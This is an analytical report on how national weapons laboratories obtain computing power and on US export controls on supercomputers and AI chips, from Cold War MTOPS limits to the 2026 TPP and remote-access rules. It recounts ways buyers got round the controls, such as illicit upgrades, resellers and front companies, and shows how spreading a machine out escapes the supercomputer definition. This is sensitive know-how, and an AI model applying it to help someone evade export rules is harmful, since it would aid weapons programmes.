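By volume, the laboratories have become small customers. NVIDIA said in 2025 that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre would house over half a million of its GPUs, more than 230 times the number TechDefused gives for Mission. Los Alamos is also buying essentially the same platform as Berkeley and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. When AMD and the department needed a machine quickly, they used a chip AMD had designed for AI companies. Sandia's managers don't sound able to dictate terms either.

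The laboratories argue that being early and demanding customers gives them more influence than their share of sales suggests. Los Alamos says it was the first major customer to deploy Nvidia's Grace Hopper, the combined CPU and GPU in Venado, and that its work helped the technology reach a wider market. This account is plausible, but it comes from the laboratory and its suppliers. Nvidia also sells its Vera CPU as a processor for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to improve the chip's memory bandwidth regardless of what Los Alamos wanted.

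AMD's MI430X is better evidence of influence because it sacrifices AI speed for native FP64, a feature AI customers would not pay for. Oak Ridge has chosen it for Discovery, and France has chosen it for Alice Recoque, its first exascale machine, according to Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026). The American laboratories therefore can't claim all the credit, but scientific customers together can evidently still get a variant made for them.

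Nvidia appears to have responded. On 16 November 2026, four days after AMD published details of the MI430X, it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific work that will ship in 2028. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its general-purpose arithmetic units, compared with about 28,000 in Rubin. It will also have a feature that speeds up work on data that are mostly zeros. This feature could help sparse solvers, depending on which patterns of zeros it can handle.

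Nvidia did not disclose the chip's double-precision (FP64) speed, memory capacity or bandwidth (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, 2026). If each core did as much FP64 work as a core in Rubin, the total would be about 58 teraflops, a fifth of the MI430X's. Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, has also mentioned native FP64 matrix hardware, so the real figure could be much higher.

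Nvidia says the reason for Rubin HPC is that AI agents working on science need fast simulations to test their ideas. If that market grows, AI customers will start paying for some of what the laboratories need, much as gamers once paid for the chips that scientists adopted. The laboratories would then get better hardware without gaining more say in its design.

For now, the laboratories have the most influence when AMD and Nvidia are competing for the same order and the laboratories' codes can run on either company's chips. Even then, they can do little about supply. The MI430X and AMD's AI chip, the MI455X, have the same memory bandwidth and probably use the same scarce memory, so AMD will have to choose whether each stack of memory it gets goes to a government laboratory or an AI company.

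## Have export controls kept fast computers from foreign weapons laboratories?

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the 1940s, largely to keep them from foreign weapons designers. The restrictions worked well during the Cold War, when few companies could build such machines. Since the 1990s they have delayed foreign laboratories and raised their costs, but have not denied them computing power for long. No public evidence shows that the lack of a fast computer ever stopped a country from building a nuclear weapon.

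### How much computing does a weapon need?

In 1986 the Department of Energy published a report on why its weapons designers needed supercomputers. The department's estimates suggest that computers mainly replaced experiments. Designing the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon took about 180 physical tests, and computation later cut that to fewer than five, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Why Are We Helping the Third World Go Nuclear?* The department also estimated that a Cray did in one second what would take a team with 1940s calculators five years. The Wisconsin Project, which works against the spread of nuclear weapons, used these figures to oppose supercomputer sales to developing countries. The Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990) warned that senior officials might soon approve supercomputers for Brazil, Israel and India.

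Supporters of the sales replied that the first bombs were designed before supercomputers existed. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, likewise said the belief that weapons design needs enormous computing power "is not and never was true". It said a personal computer was enough for a basic design and test data mattered more than speed. Even Christopher Cox's House committee, which wanted tighter controls on China, called fast computers useful but "not necessary" for designing warheads.

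The two sides were mostly describing different tasks. Building a simple first weapon takes little computing, but designing compact modern warheads, or maintaining old ones without testing, takes much more, especially for a country with few past tests to calibrate its codes.

In June 1998 the Department of Energy finished a study of which countries would gain most from faster computers. GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which investigates government programmes for Congress, summarised the study in *Export Controls* (1998). The department put China first, particularly under a test ban. China had conducted 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. India and Pakistan could make better use of modest machines after their own tests in May 1998. Russia already had so much test data that faster computers would help little with new designs, but they could make it more confident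 in its existing weapons. A new nuclear state would gain almost nothing.

The Cox committee estimated the computer speeds useful for weapons modelling in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the unit of the export limits. Machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could help with two-dimensional models, though the committee said their exact value was unclear. A complete three-dimensional model needed at least a million MTOPS, roughly the speed of Sandia's ASCI Red.

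### How the limits worked

Japan was the only serious rival to American supercomputer makers in the 1980s, so the two governments agreed in 1984 to control exports together. At first they listed about ten machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a speed limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware alone. In a simplified version of the formula, a 64-bit operation counted as one and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Each additional processor sharing the same memory counted as three-quarters of the first. Suppose a processor can do a billion 64-bit operations per second, or 1,000 MTOPS. A machine with four of them rates 1,000 × (1 + 3 × 0.75) = 3,250 MTOPS, and one with 16 rates 1,000 × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = 12,250.

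The early controls had a clear effect on Soviet computing. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which the Soviet bloc had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful machine the Soviet Union produced in series, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had ten processors and reached 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. The controls left Soviet weapons designers with slower computers, but they compensated with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union conducted more than 700 of them and built a full range of weapons.

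The limit then rose quickly. The first two rows below give the official definition of a supercomputer, and the others give the level above which a sale to Russia or China needed a licence.

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. Manufacturers had pressed for each increase because ordinary office machines kept exceeding the limit. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports that the 195-MTOPS limit covered some workstations by 1993.

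### What makes a computer controllable?

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to set the limit that did not depend on lobbying. They argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military work needs fast computers, some hostile country is able to do that work, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

These conditions set a floor and a ceiling for the limit. The floor is the speed of the fastest machine that governments can't realistically track, because they couldn't enforce a lower limit. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor at which important military work becomes possible. If the floor rises above the speeds needed for all such work, no limit would be useful.

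To find the floor, the study considered how hard machines were to track. Small machines are easier to move than large ones, and old ones end up on the second-hand market. Manufacturers can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and they lose track of machines sold through dealers. A low starting price also matters because it widens the market.

Upgrades were the hardest problem for export controls. Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the smaller version, switch it off, add processor boards and switch it back on without the company knowing.

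On this basis, Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. By their forecast, the floor would pass the first of these levels within two years and the second by the end of the decade.

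The Clinton administration announced looser export rules in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer, while states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier. Civilian buyers there could have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without a licence, but military buyers needed a licence for anything above 2,000. The exporter had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. The government approved 395 licences in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997, according to GAO.

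GAO criticized the evidence behind the decision. It found that the Stanford study had no data to show that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The study also did not assess what other countries could do with the machines, although the government had requested this. Goodman replied that the government had not collected the necessary data. The researchers had about three months for the whole project.

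GAO also found that Russia and China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere, because American companies dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. This is good reason to think that refusing an export still made such machines harder to get in 1998. But the finding doesn't address upgrades and resale, since a buyer can get an American machine through a dealer without needing a foreign manufacturer.

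### The machines that reached Russia

Russia's two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, wanted American computers in the mid-1990s. Ivan Sofronov, who ran computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, had co-written a paper with American researchers on how far such machines could be controlled (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, *High-Performance Computing*, 1994).

The US government refused to license IBM and Convex, a Hewlett-Packard subsidiary, to sell computers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. Convex had told the Commerce Department that its computers would model groundwater and air pollution, but an American weapons expert quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Will U.S. Supercomputers Design Russian A-Bombs?* could not imagine that the laboratories would keep the computers out of weapons work. The Convex machine was rated at 35,000 MTOPS, at least ten times as high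 as any computer then in Russia, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 had bought several computers from Silicon Graphics, which had not applied for an export licence. Johnston reports that the company's chief executive said Russian officials had described the work as environmental science. The laboratory's website, however, mentioned nuclear explosives. IBM machines also reached Arzamas-16 without a licence, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

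Press reports put the Silicon Graphics computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. GAO estimated that together they might reach 9,000 or even 14,000, which would give Chelyabinsk-70 between a quarter and two-fifths of the speed of the Convex machine that the government had refused. Mikhailov said the new computers were ten times faster than anything Russia had before. The refusal still denied the laboratory most of the speed it wanted, but the Energy Department considered Russia the country that least needed the computers for design.

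The case was a bad sign for enforcement. The American government learned of the sale because a minister boasted about it.

### The machines that reached China

China bought many more machines, nearly all of them legally. The Cox committee counted up to 603 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996, although 434 were planned sales that exporters had reported for the first nine months of 1998. About three-quarters of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS. The US government licensed the two fastest, rated at a little over 10,000 MTOPS, in 1998.

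The evidence about where the computers went in China is much weaker than in the Russian case. The committee judged that China was using fast computers in nuclear weapons work, but it published no proof that any particular American machine was used this way. In the clearest nuclear case, which was older and smaller, a Texas company called New World Transtechnology admitted illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992, and a court fined it $10,000.

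The sale of a Sun Microsystems computer shows how a buyer could hide its identity. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer sold the computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but it changed hands before delivery and went to Changsha, in Hunan province, in March 1997. The paperwork named a technical college there. China's trade ministry later said that the college did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. The control eventually worked, and Sun got the machine back that November, after the buyer had had it for about eight months.

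According to a June 1997 report that Johnston cites, Chinese buyers were ordering machines rated just below 2,000 MTOPS and adding boards to take them above the limit. GAO asked government agencies for evidence of illegal upgrades and got none. Such upgrades may have been rare, or nobody may have been able to detect them.

Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to give ten days' notice before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, so that officials could demand a licence. It also required the Commerce Department to check on each machine after delivery, and it required the President to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the limit for these countries.

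The checks achieved little. China agreed to them only in June 1998, under conditions that excluded machines already delivered. Officials had completed one check by mid-November. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was calculating. Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that a user could easily hide the calculations, and that uncovering them would take an expert analysis of the computer's internal records.

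### Clusters

The Stanford study had left clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers joined by a network, almost entirely out of its calculation of the floor. Goodman and colleagues accepted that nobody could control clusters, since their parts were on sale everywhere and the software was free. But the networks of 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well when each processor could work alone for a long time, and badly on problems that need constant exchanges of data, such as weather models, sparse equations and many weapons calculations.

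The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, was similarly cautious that year. It thought a user could spend six months to a year linking machines with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and get the useful power of a single machine rated at 20,000.

Networks later improved, partly through the American weapons laboratories' PathForward contracts. Any foreign laboratory that could buy commercial chips could then build large machines in the same way.

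A limit on the speed of each computer can't prevent buyers from linking many computers into a faster cluster. In 2004 the Chinese company Dawning built the Dawning 4000A, a cluster with 2,560 AMD processors, for a computing centre in Shanghai. It reached 8.1 teraflops on Linpack and entered the ranking of the world's fastest computers at number ten. For 64-bit work an MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second, so this was about eight million MTOPS, more than 40 times the limit at the time. Each computer in the cluster was far below the limit. The cluster also far exceeded the million MTOPS that the Cox committee had associated with three-dimensional weapons models.

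People in Washington had expected the problem. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the follow-up to the Stanford study, retested the three conditions in 1998. It discussed rating each computer by the largest configuration it could reach, which would have dealt with upgrades but not with clusters. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000), by weapons scientists, considered what clusters of commercial parts meant for the controls. CRS's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for Congress, counted a cluster of easily available PCs as a high-performance computer.

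Raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS saved exporters a lot of paperwork, and it probably gave weapons laboratories little that they could not already build. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, but the new measure still rated one computer at a time.

### Tianhe-2 and the refusal of Intel's chips

By 2010 China had the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-1A, and most of its speed came from Nvidia GPUs. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, designed it. The university's next machine, Tianhe-2, became the world's fastest in 2013, using 32,000 Intel CPUs and 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. It reached 33.9 petaflops on the Linpack benchmark, and its designers planned to upgrade it to a peak of about 100 petaflops with newer Intel chips.

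The US government stopped the upgrade by controlling the buyer rather than the chip's speed. It told Intel in August 2014 that the sale needed a licence, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 it put the university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. In the official notice, the government said it believed the two Tianhe machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities", but it gave no public evidence.

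The university replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in the world ranking in June 2018 with 61.4 petaflops on Linpack and a peak of about 101. It still used the Intel CPUs that China had bought before the refusal.

| | Tianhe-2 (2013) | Tianhe-2A (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Intel Xeon Phi | Matrix-2000 |
| Linpack speed (petaflops) | 33.9 | 61.4 |
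| Peak speed (petaflops) | 54.9 | 100.7 |
| Power (megawatts) | 17.8 | 18.5 |

The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by two or three years and forced programmers to adapt their codes to an unfamiliar chip. But China gained a team that had designed, manufactured and installed a large accelerator. The university had started the design before the refusal became public, so the ban was not the only reason the chip was developed, though it did guarantee a customer.

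India had responded to restrictions in much the same way. It received a Cray in the 1980s on conditions that kept most of its scientists away from the machine. Goodman and colleagues report that frustration with these conditions led Indian institutes to build their own parallel computers, the Param series. More than 30 were eventually installed in India and abroad, including in Canada and Germany. But India had not learned to make the chips, and the early Params used commercial processors from Intel and a British company.

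### Sunway and the later listings

China was also developing a second family of supercomputers, Sunway, regardless of American policy. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, became the world's fastest computer in June 2016, with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and a Linpack speed of 93 petaflops. That was only 14 months after the Intel refusal became public, too soon for China to have developed a new chip in response. An earlier Sunway machine had already used Chinese processors in 2011.

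TaihuLight was much weaker on calculations that depend on memory. Each of its processors could do about 3.1 teraflops in double precision but had only 136 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. Its ridge point was therefore about 22 operations per byte, so a simple grid update could use at most 2 per cent of its speed. On the sparse benchmark HPCG, it first scored 0.37 petaflops, while Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips, scored 0.58. On Linpack, China's new processors were much better than the American ones they replaced, but they still lagged behind them on many of the calculations a weapons laboratory runs.

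The United States later added the companies and centres behind these machines to its export-control list. In June 2019 it added Sugon, the former Dawning, along with the institute in Wuxi that developed the Sunway machines and several companies connected with Hygon, which made server processors under licence from AMD. In April 2021 it added four more national supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including Phytium, whose processors grew out of work at the defence university. The Washington Post reported that month that a Chinese military research centre was using Phytium chips in a supercomputer for hypersonic missile research.

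The listings hurt companies most where they relied on foreign partners. AMD stopped supplying new designs to its Chinese venture. Phytium designed its own chips, but TSMC made them in Taiwan and reportedly stopped taking new orders from it. China had been developing three exascale machines. By 2021 two were reportedly running, a new Sunway and a new Tianhe, both with Chinese-designed processors. The third, Sugon's, depended on technology from AMD and fell behind.

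Chinese centres also became secretive, and for several years they did not enter their best machines in the world ranking. Researchers seeking recognition still revealed some details. A team that won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, in 2021 described a simulation on more than 41 million cores of the new Sunway. The listings thus made it harder for American analysts to follow Chinese progress, because published benchmark scores had been one of the best ways to do so.

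### What the weapons institute bought

The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's nuclear weapons. The United States put it on the Entity List in 1997, so American companies have needed a licence to sell it chips since then. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had still obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020.

The reporters reviewed the academy's public procurement documents and scientific papers. The procurement documents showed purchases from resellers in China, including some for a laboratory that studies fluid dynamics. At least 34 papers from the previous decade mentioned American chips, and experts told the newspaper that at least seven of these described research that could help maintain nuclear weapons.

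The findings are good evidence that this buyer obtained chips despite the ban, but much weaker evidence of how much the chips helped its weapons work. The chips included ordinary server CPUs and graphics cards of a kind that PC gamers buy, and a dozen known purchases are far from enough for a leading supercomputer. Fluid dynamics has many uses outside weapons, and a paper that mentions a chip does not show what else the chip was used for. But the reporters could count only purchases and papers that the academy had made public. A weapons institute is unlikely to publish its most sensitive orders, so the true number of purchases is probably higher.

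The suppliers were also different from those of the 1990s, when Silicon Graphics and IBM dealt with Russian laboratories and prosecutors could punish a company for that. American courts cannot in practice reach a reseller in China who buys a few graphics cards in a shop, and neither Intel nor Nvidia can track every card it sells.

### Did the delay justify the cost?

The strongest argument for the controls is that even a temporary delay can matter. A laboratory that gets a machine three years late has to use coarser models in the meantime, and American laboratories have something faster by the time it arrives. The Convex refusal and the Tianhe-2 refusal both had this effect. Buyers who have to use front companies and resellers also pay more, get no technical support and can't plan a large machine around parts that might not arrive.

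However, each refusal made domestic chips more attractive to Chinese buyers, who would otherwise have had little reason to choose them. It is hard to say how much difference this made. China was funding its own processors well before 2015, partly out of national pride and commercial ambition. TaihuLight would almost certainly have been built even if Intel had been allowed to export its chips, though the Matrix-2000 might then have remained a research project. A fair test would compare Chinese spending on supercomputer chips before and after 2015, but the military pays for much of this work and doesn't publish its budgets.

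The record suggests that chip factories are harder to replace than chips. The defence university replaced Intel's accelerator within about three years because it could design a chip and find a factory to make it. In 2021, Phytium had a more serious problem because it could not replace the factory that made its chips. The US rules introduced in October 2022 restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so they at least aimed at the harder thing to replace.

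However much the delay mattered, China now has a supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, that outperforms Livermore's El Capitan on both Linpack and the sparse test. No public evidence shows that the weapons academy uses it. If the academy can use LineShine or a similar machine, its designers have as much computing power for this kind of physics as Livermore's, but they still have only 45 nuclear tests to check their codes against.

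## What do today's chip rules measure, and can they tell AI from physics?

Since October 2022, US export rules have measured fast hardware in two ways. One scores each chip, in practice by its speed in the low-precision formats that AI uses. The other adds up the double- or single-precision speed of a whole machine, which is closer to what physicists need. Neither separates AI from physics well. For sales to China, the rules now treat El Capitan's chip more leniently than Nvidia's B300, although the B300 has only about a hundredth of the El Capitan chip's native double-precision speed.

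### From double precision to AI

When the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in 2006, officials considered counting a computer's processors, or including the speed of its memory and internal network. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), these measures were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers than the old formula. Officials chose double precision as the most meaningful measure. They also wanted the formula to distinguish vector computers, which they thought had much more value for national security.

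The 2022 rules had broader aims. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accuses China of using advanced chips and supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The document mentions both the computing "necessary to model nuclear explosions" and AI for military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance. BIS's older controls on exports for weapons work generally applied only if the exporter knew about that work. China's policy of merging civilian and military research made this harder to know, so BIS restricted the chips themselves.

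A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added that AI models trained on these chips could help improve weapon design. If so, an AI chip matters to weapons work even when it runs physics codes badly, and BIS has less reason to distinguish AI uses from physics uses.

### Scoring a chip

The chip measure is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Advertised speeds already count each of these steps as two operations, so TPP is simply teraflops times bits, without the "sparse" mode. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's datasheet speeds for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, give these scores:

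| Format | Speed (teraflops) | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP64, general-purpose units | 34 | 64 | 2,176 |

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's TPP the same when the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, but it still favours FP16 over double precision (FP64). An FP64 multiplier takes up something like 23 times the area of an FP16 one, but each of its operations counts only four times as much. By this rough estimate, a given area of silicon adds about six times as much TPP when used for FP16 as when used for FP64.

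The 2022 limit used the same kind of score plus a test of interconnect speed. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it fell just inside. Nvidia then made two versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which escaped the limit with their AI speed intact. (Nvidia also cut the H800's FP64 speed to about one teraflop, which the chip limit did not require.)

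In October 2023 BIS replaced the interconnect test with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. It stops a buyer from getting round the limit with several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. The rule has two bands:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
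|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rule exempts a chip below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, according to Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. For the lower band, BIS created an exception that let exporters ship without a licence if they notified the agency and it did not object within 25 days.

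The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains how to measure die area. Exporters count the whole logic die, including any memory built into it, but not high-bandwidth memory. If the maker stacks logic dies on top of each other, exporters count every layer.

The H200's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19, far inside the upper band. Without its AI formats it would score 4,288, with a density of 5.3, and drop to the lower band. Without its tensor cores it would score 2,176, with a density of 2.7, and fall outside the rule, although it could still run most physics codes about as fast as it does now.

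Nvidia designed the H20, a later chip for China, to fall just below these limits. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is about 2.9. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* called it powerful for running trained AI models, and argued that this work had become much more important to AI development since BIS set the limits. The H20 is poor for physics, with an FP64 speed of about one teraflop. The rule therefore allowed a chip that was good for AI, the use it was mainly meant to restrict. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

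### Defining a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A note to the definition relates this volume to racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, 400 of which would fill it. The volume may include adjacent floors of a building and the gaps between racks.

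An exporter needs a licence for certain listed items if it knows they are for a supercomputer in China, even if the chips are below the TPP limits. JD Supra describes this as an end-use restriction. BIS extended it in 2023 to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

Officials said they wanted to reach only China's most advanced systems, according to *What's a supercomputer?*, a Reuters report carried by Gulf News. The 100-petaflop threshold fits that aim better than the needs of weapons design. China's Tianhe-2A had a peak of 100.7 petaflops, just above the threshold. But ASCI's original target for three-dimensional weapons simulation was 100 teraflops, a thousandth of the threshold, and two H100s now have a higher theoretical peak than that.

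Jack Dongarra, who helps run the TOP500 ranking, objected to defining a supercomputer by a fixed number because what counts as one changes over time. Other experts in the report wondered whether Alibaba's and ByteDance's data centres would soon meet the definition, which officials had not intended. One suggested that a Chinese centre could avoid the definition by spreading a machine out and connecting its parts with optical fibre.

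Spreading a machine out looks practical. A machine as fast as El Capitan would have to fill at least 28 blocks of 41,600 cubic feet to stay below 100 petaflops in each. At 6,400 square feet per block, it would cover about 179,000 square feet, equal to a square roughly 130 metres on each side. Light takes about 0.65 microseconds to travel that distance through fibre, compared with the one or two microseconds a message in such a machine typically takes. The extra building and cabling would cost money, but most codes would probably not slow down much.

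### How many chips make a supercomputer?

The table uses each chip's fastest native FP64 speed, including its tensor cores, because the definition refers to a theoretical maximum. If BIS counted only general-purpose units, the first H100 figure would double to about 2,900.

| Chip | Chips for 100 petaflops, native FP64 | Chips for 100 petaflops, emulated FP64 | Chips for 200 petaflops, single precision |
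|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,500 | 810 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 77,000 | 740 | 2,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The emulated figure for Rubin uses the 200 teraflops that Nvidia advertises. The figures for the H100 and B300 use theoretical ceilings of 124 and 135 teraflops. The best speed AMD's researchers measured on a B300 was 74 teraflops, which would make the count about 1,350.

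A B300 cluster could hardly ever count as a supercomputer on native double precision alone. Nvidia fits 72 of the chips in a rack, so 400 racks would hold 28,800 chips and reach only 37 petaflops. But 38 racks are enough to exceed the single-precision limit, and companies now train large AI models on far bigger clusters. The supercomputer definition therefore covers nearly every large AI cluster, unless the owner spreads it out, even though it is the definition that looks most like a measure of physics.

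BIS has not said in any published guidance whether emulated speed counts. The two notes to the definition don't mention it, and neither do the FAQs that BIS issued in December 2023 or its earlier *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). The phrase "maximum theoretical compute capacity" could support either reading. Nvidia advertises a peak speed for emulation on Rubin, which is a good reason to include it. But that speed applies only to matrix multiplication, and it depends on software that researchers are still improving. If emulated speed counted, a machine could become a supercomputer under the definition when its owner installed a new library.

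Counting emulation would affect fewer machines than the FP64 figures suggest. A cluster of 3,000 B300s is a supercomputer either way because of its single-precision speed. The classification is uncertain for clusters of roughly 740 to 2,700 B300s, 500 to 1,500 Rubins or 810 to 1,500 H100s.

It is similarly unclear whether TF32, an Nvidia format, counts as single precision. A TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory, but the chip uses only 19 of them when it multiplies. If TF32 did count, about 400 H100s would be enough.

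### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. These limits are just above the MI325X's TPP of 20,919 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

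BIS attached many conditions to the exports. China can receive at most half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as customers in the United States have received, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that military users and companies on the Entity List will not get remote access to them.

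The exporter has to report TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power. Double-precision speed is not on the list, so the laboratory does not need to check it. The list does include memory bandwidth, which is the best single guide to how fast most physics codes will run. Officials saw practical difficulties in using memory bandwidth in 2006, but it now appears in every datasheet.

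El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, meets both limits. Its BF16 speed of 980.6 teraflops gives a TPP of 15,690, and its memory moves 5,300 gigabytes per second. AMD could therefore apply to sell it to a civilian buyer in China on the same terms as an H200. If Livermore's purchase counts towards American sales, the 50 per cent cap would allow AMD to sell China at least half as many chips as El Capitan contains. BIS could still refuse, and would have an obvious reason to, but the two performance limits would not prompt it to look more closely at this chip than at an H200.

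Under the rule, China may apply for the H200 on favourable terms but can expect a refusal for the B300, even though the B300 is much slower at some physics. On the simple grid update described earlier, an H200 could reach about 2.1 teraflops and a B300 only 1.3, unless somebody rewrites the code to use emulation.

The January rule did not change the supercomputer definition. It amended section 744.23, which contains the supercomputer control, but only to extend case-by-case review to a different part of the section, which covers chips for companies based in restricted countries. A Chinese buyer who put 1,500 H200s in one hall would still have a supercomputer, and the exporter would still need a licence under the supercomputer control. It is less clear how BIS would review the application. The new policy takes priority when an application fits more than one policy, but BIS has not explained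 whether that priority extends to the supercomputer control.

### The November 2026 rule

The earlier rules restricted chip shipments, but Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed this for large amounts of computing. According to the National Law Review (2026), the new section 744.24 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count together. Providers already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United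 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold, since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. Their combined FP64 peak would be 758 × 67 teraflops, or about 51 petaflops, half the supercomputer threshold. That cluster is tiny for training AI models, but it has about two-fifths of the peak speed of Livermore's Sierra and a smaller share of its memory bandwidth.

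Other chips give very different results. The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within 12 million TPP. The scores for the H100, MI325X, B200 and B300 are National Law Review's, and the others follow from the makers' specifications. (Some versions of the B200 and B300 are about a tenth faster than it assumes.)

| Chip | TPP | Native FP64 (teraflops) | Chips within the limit | Their combined FP64 (petaflops) |
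|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 6,128 | 95.7 | 1,958 | 187 |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 15,690 | 122.6 | 764 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 163.4 | 573 | 94 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 67 | 757 | 51 |
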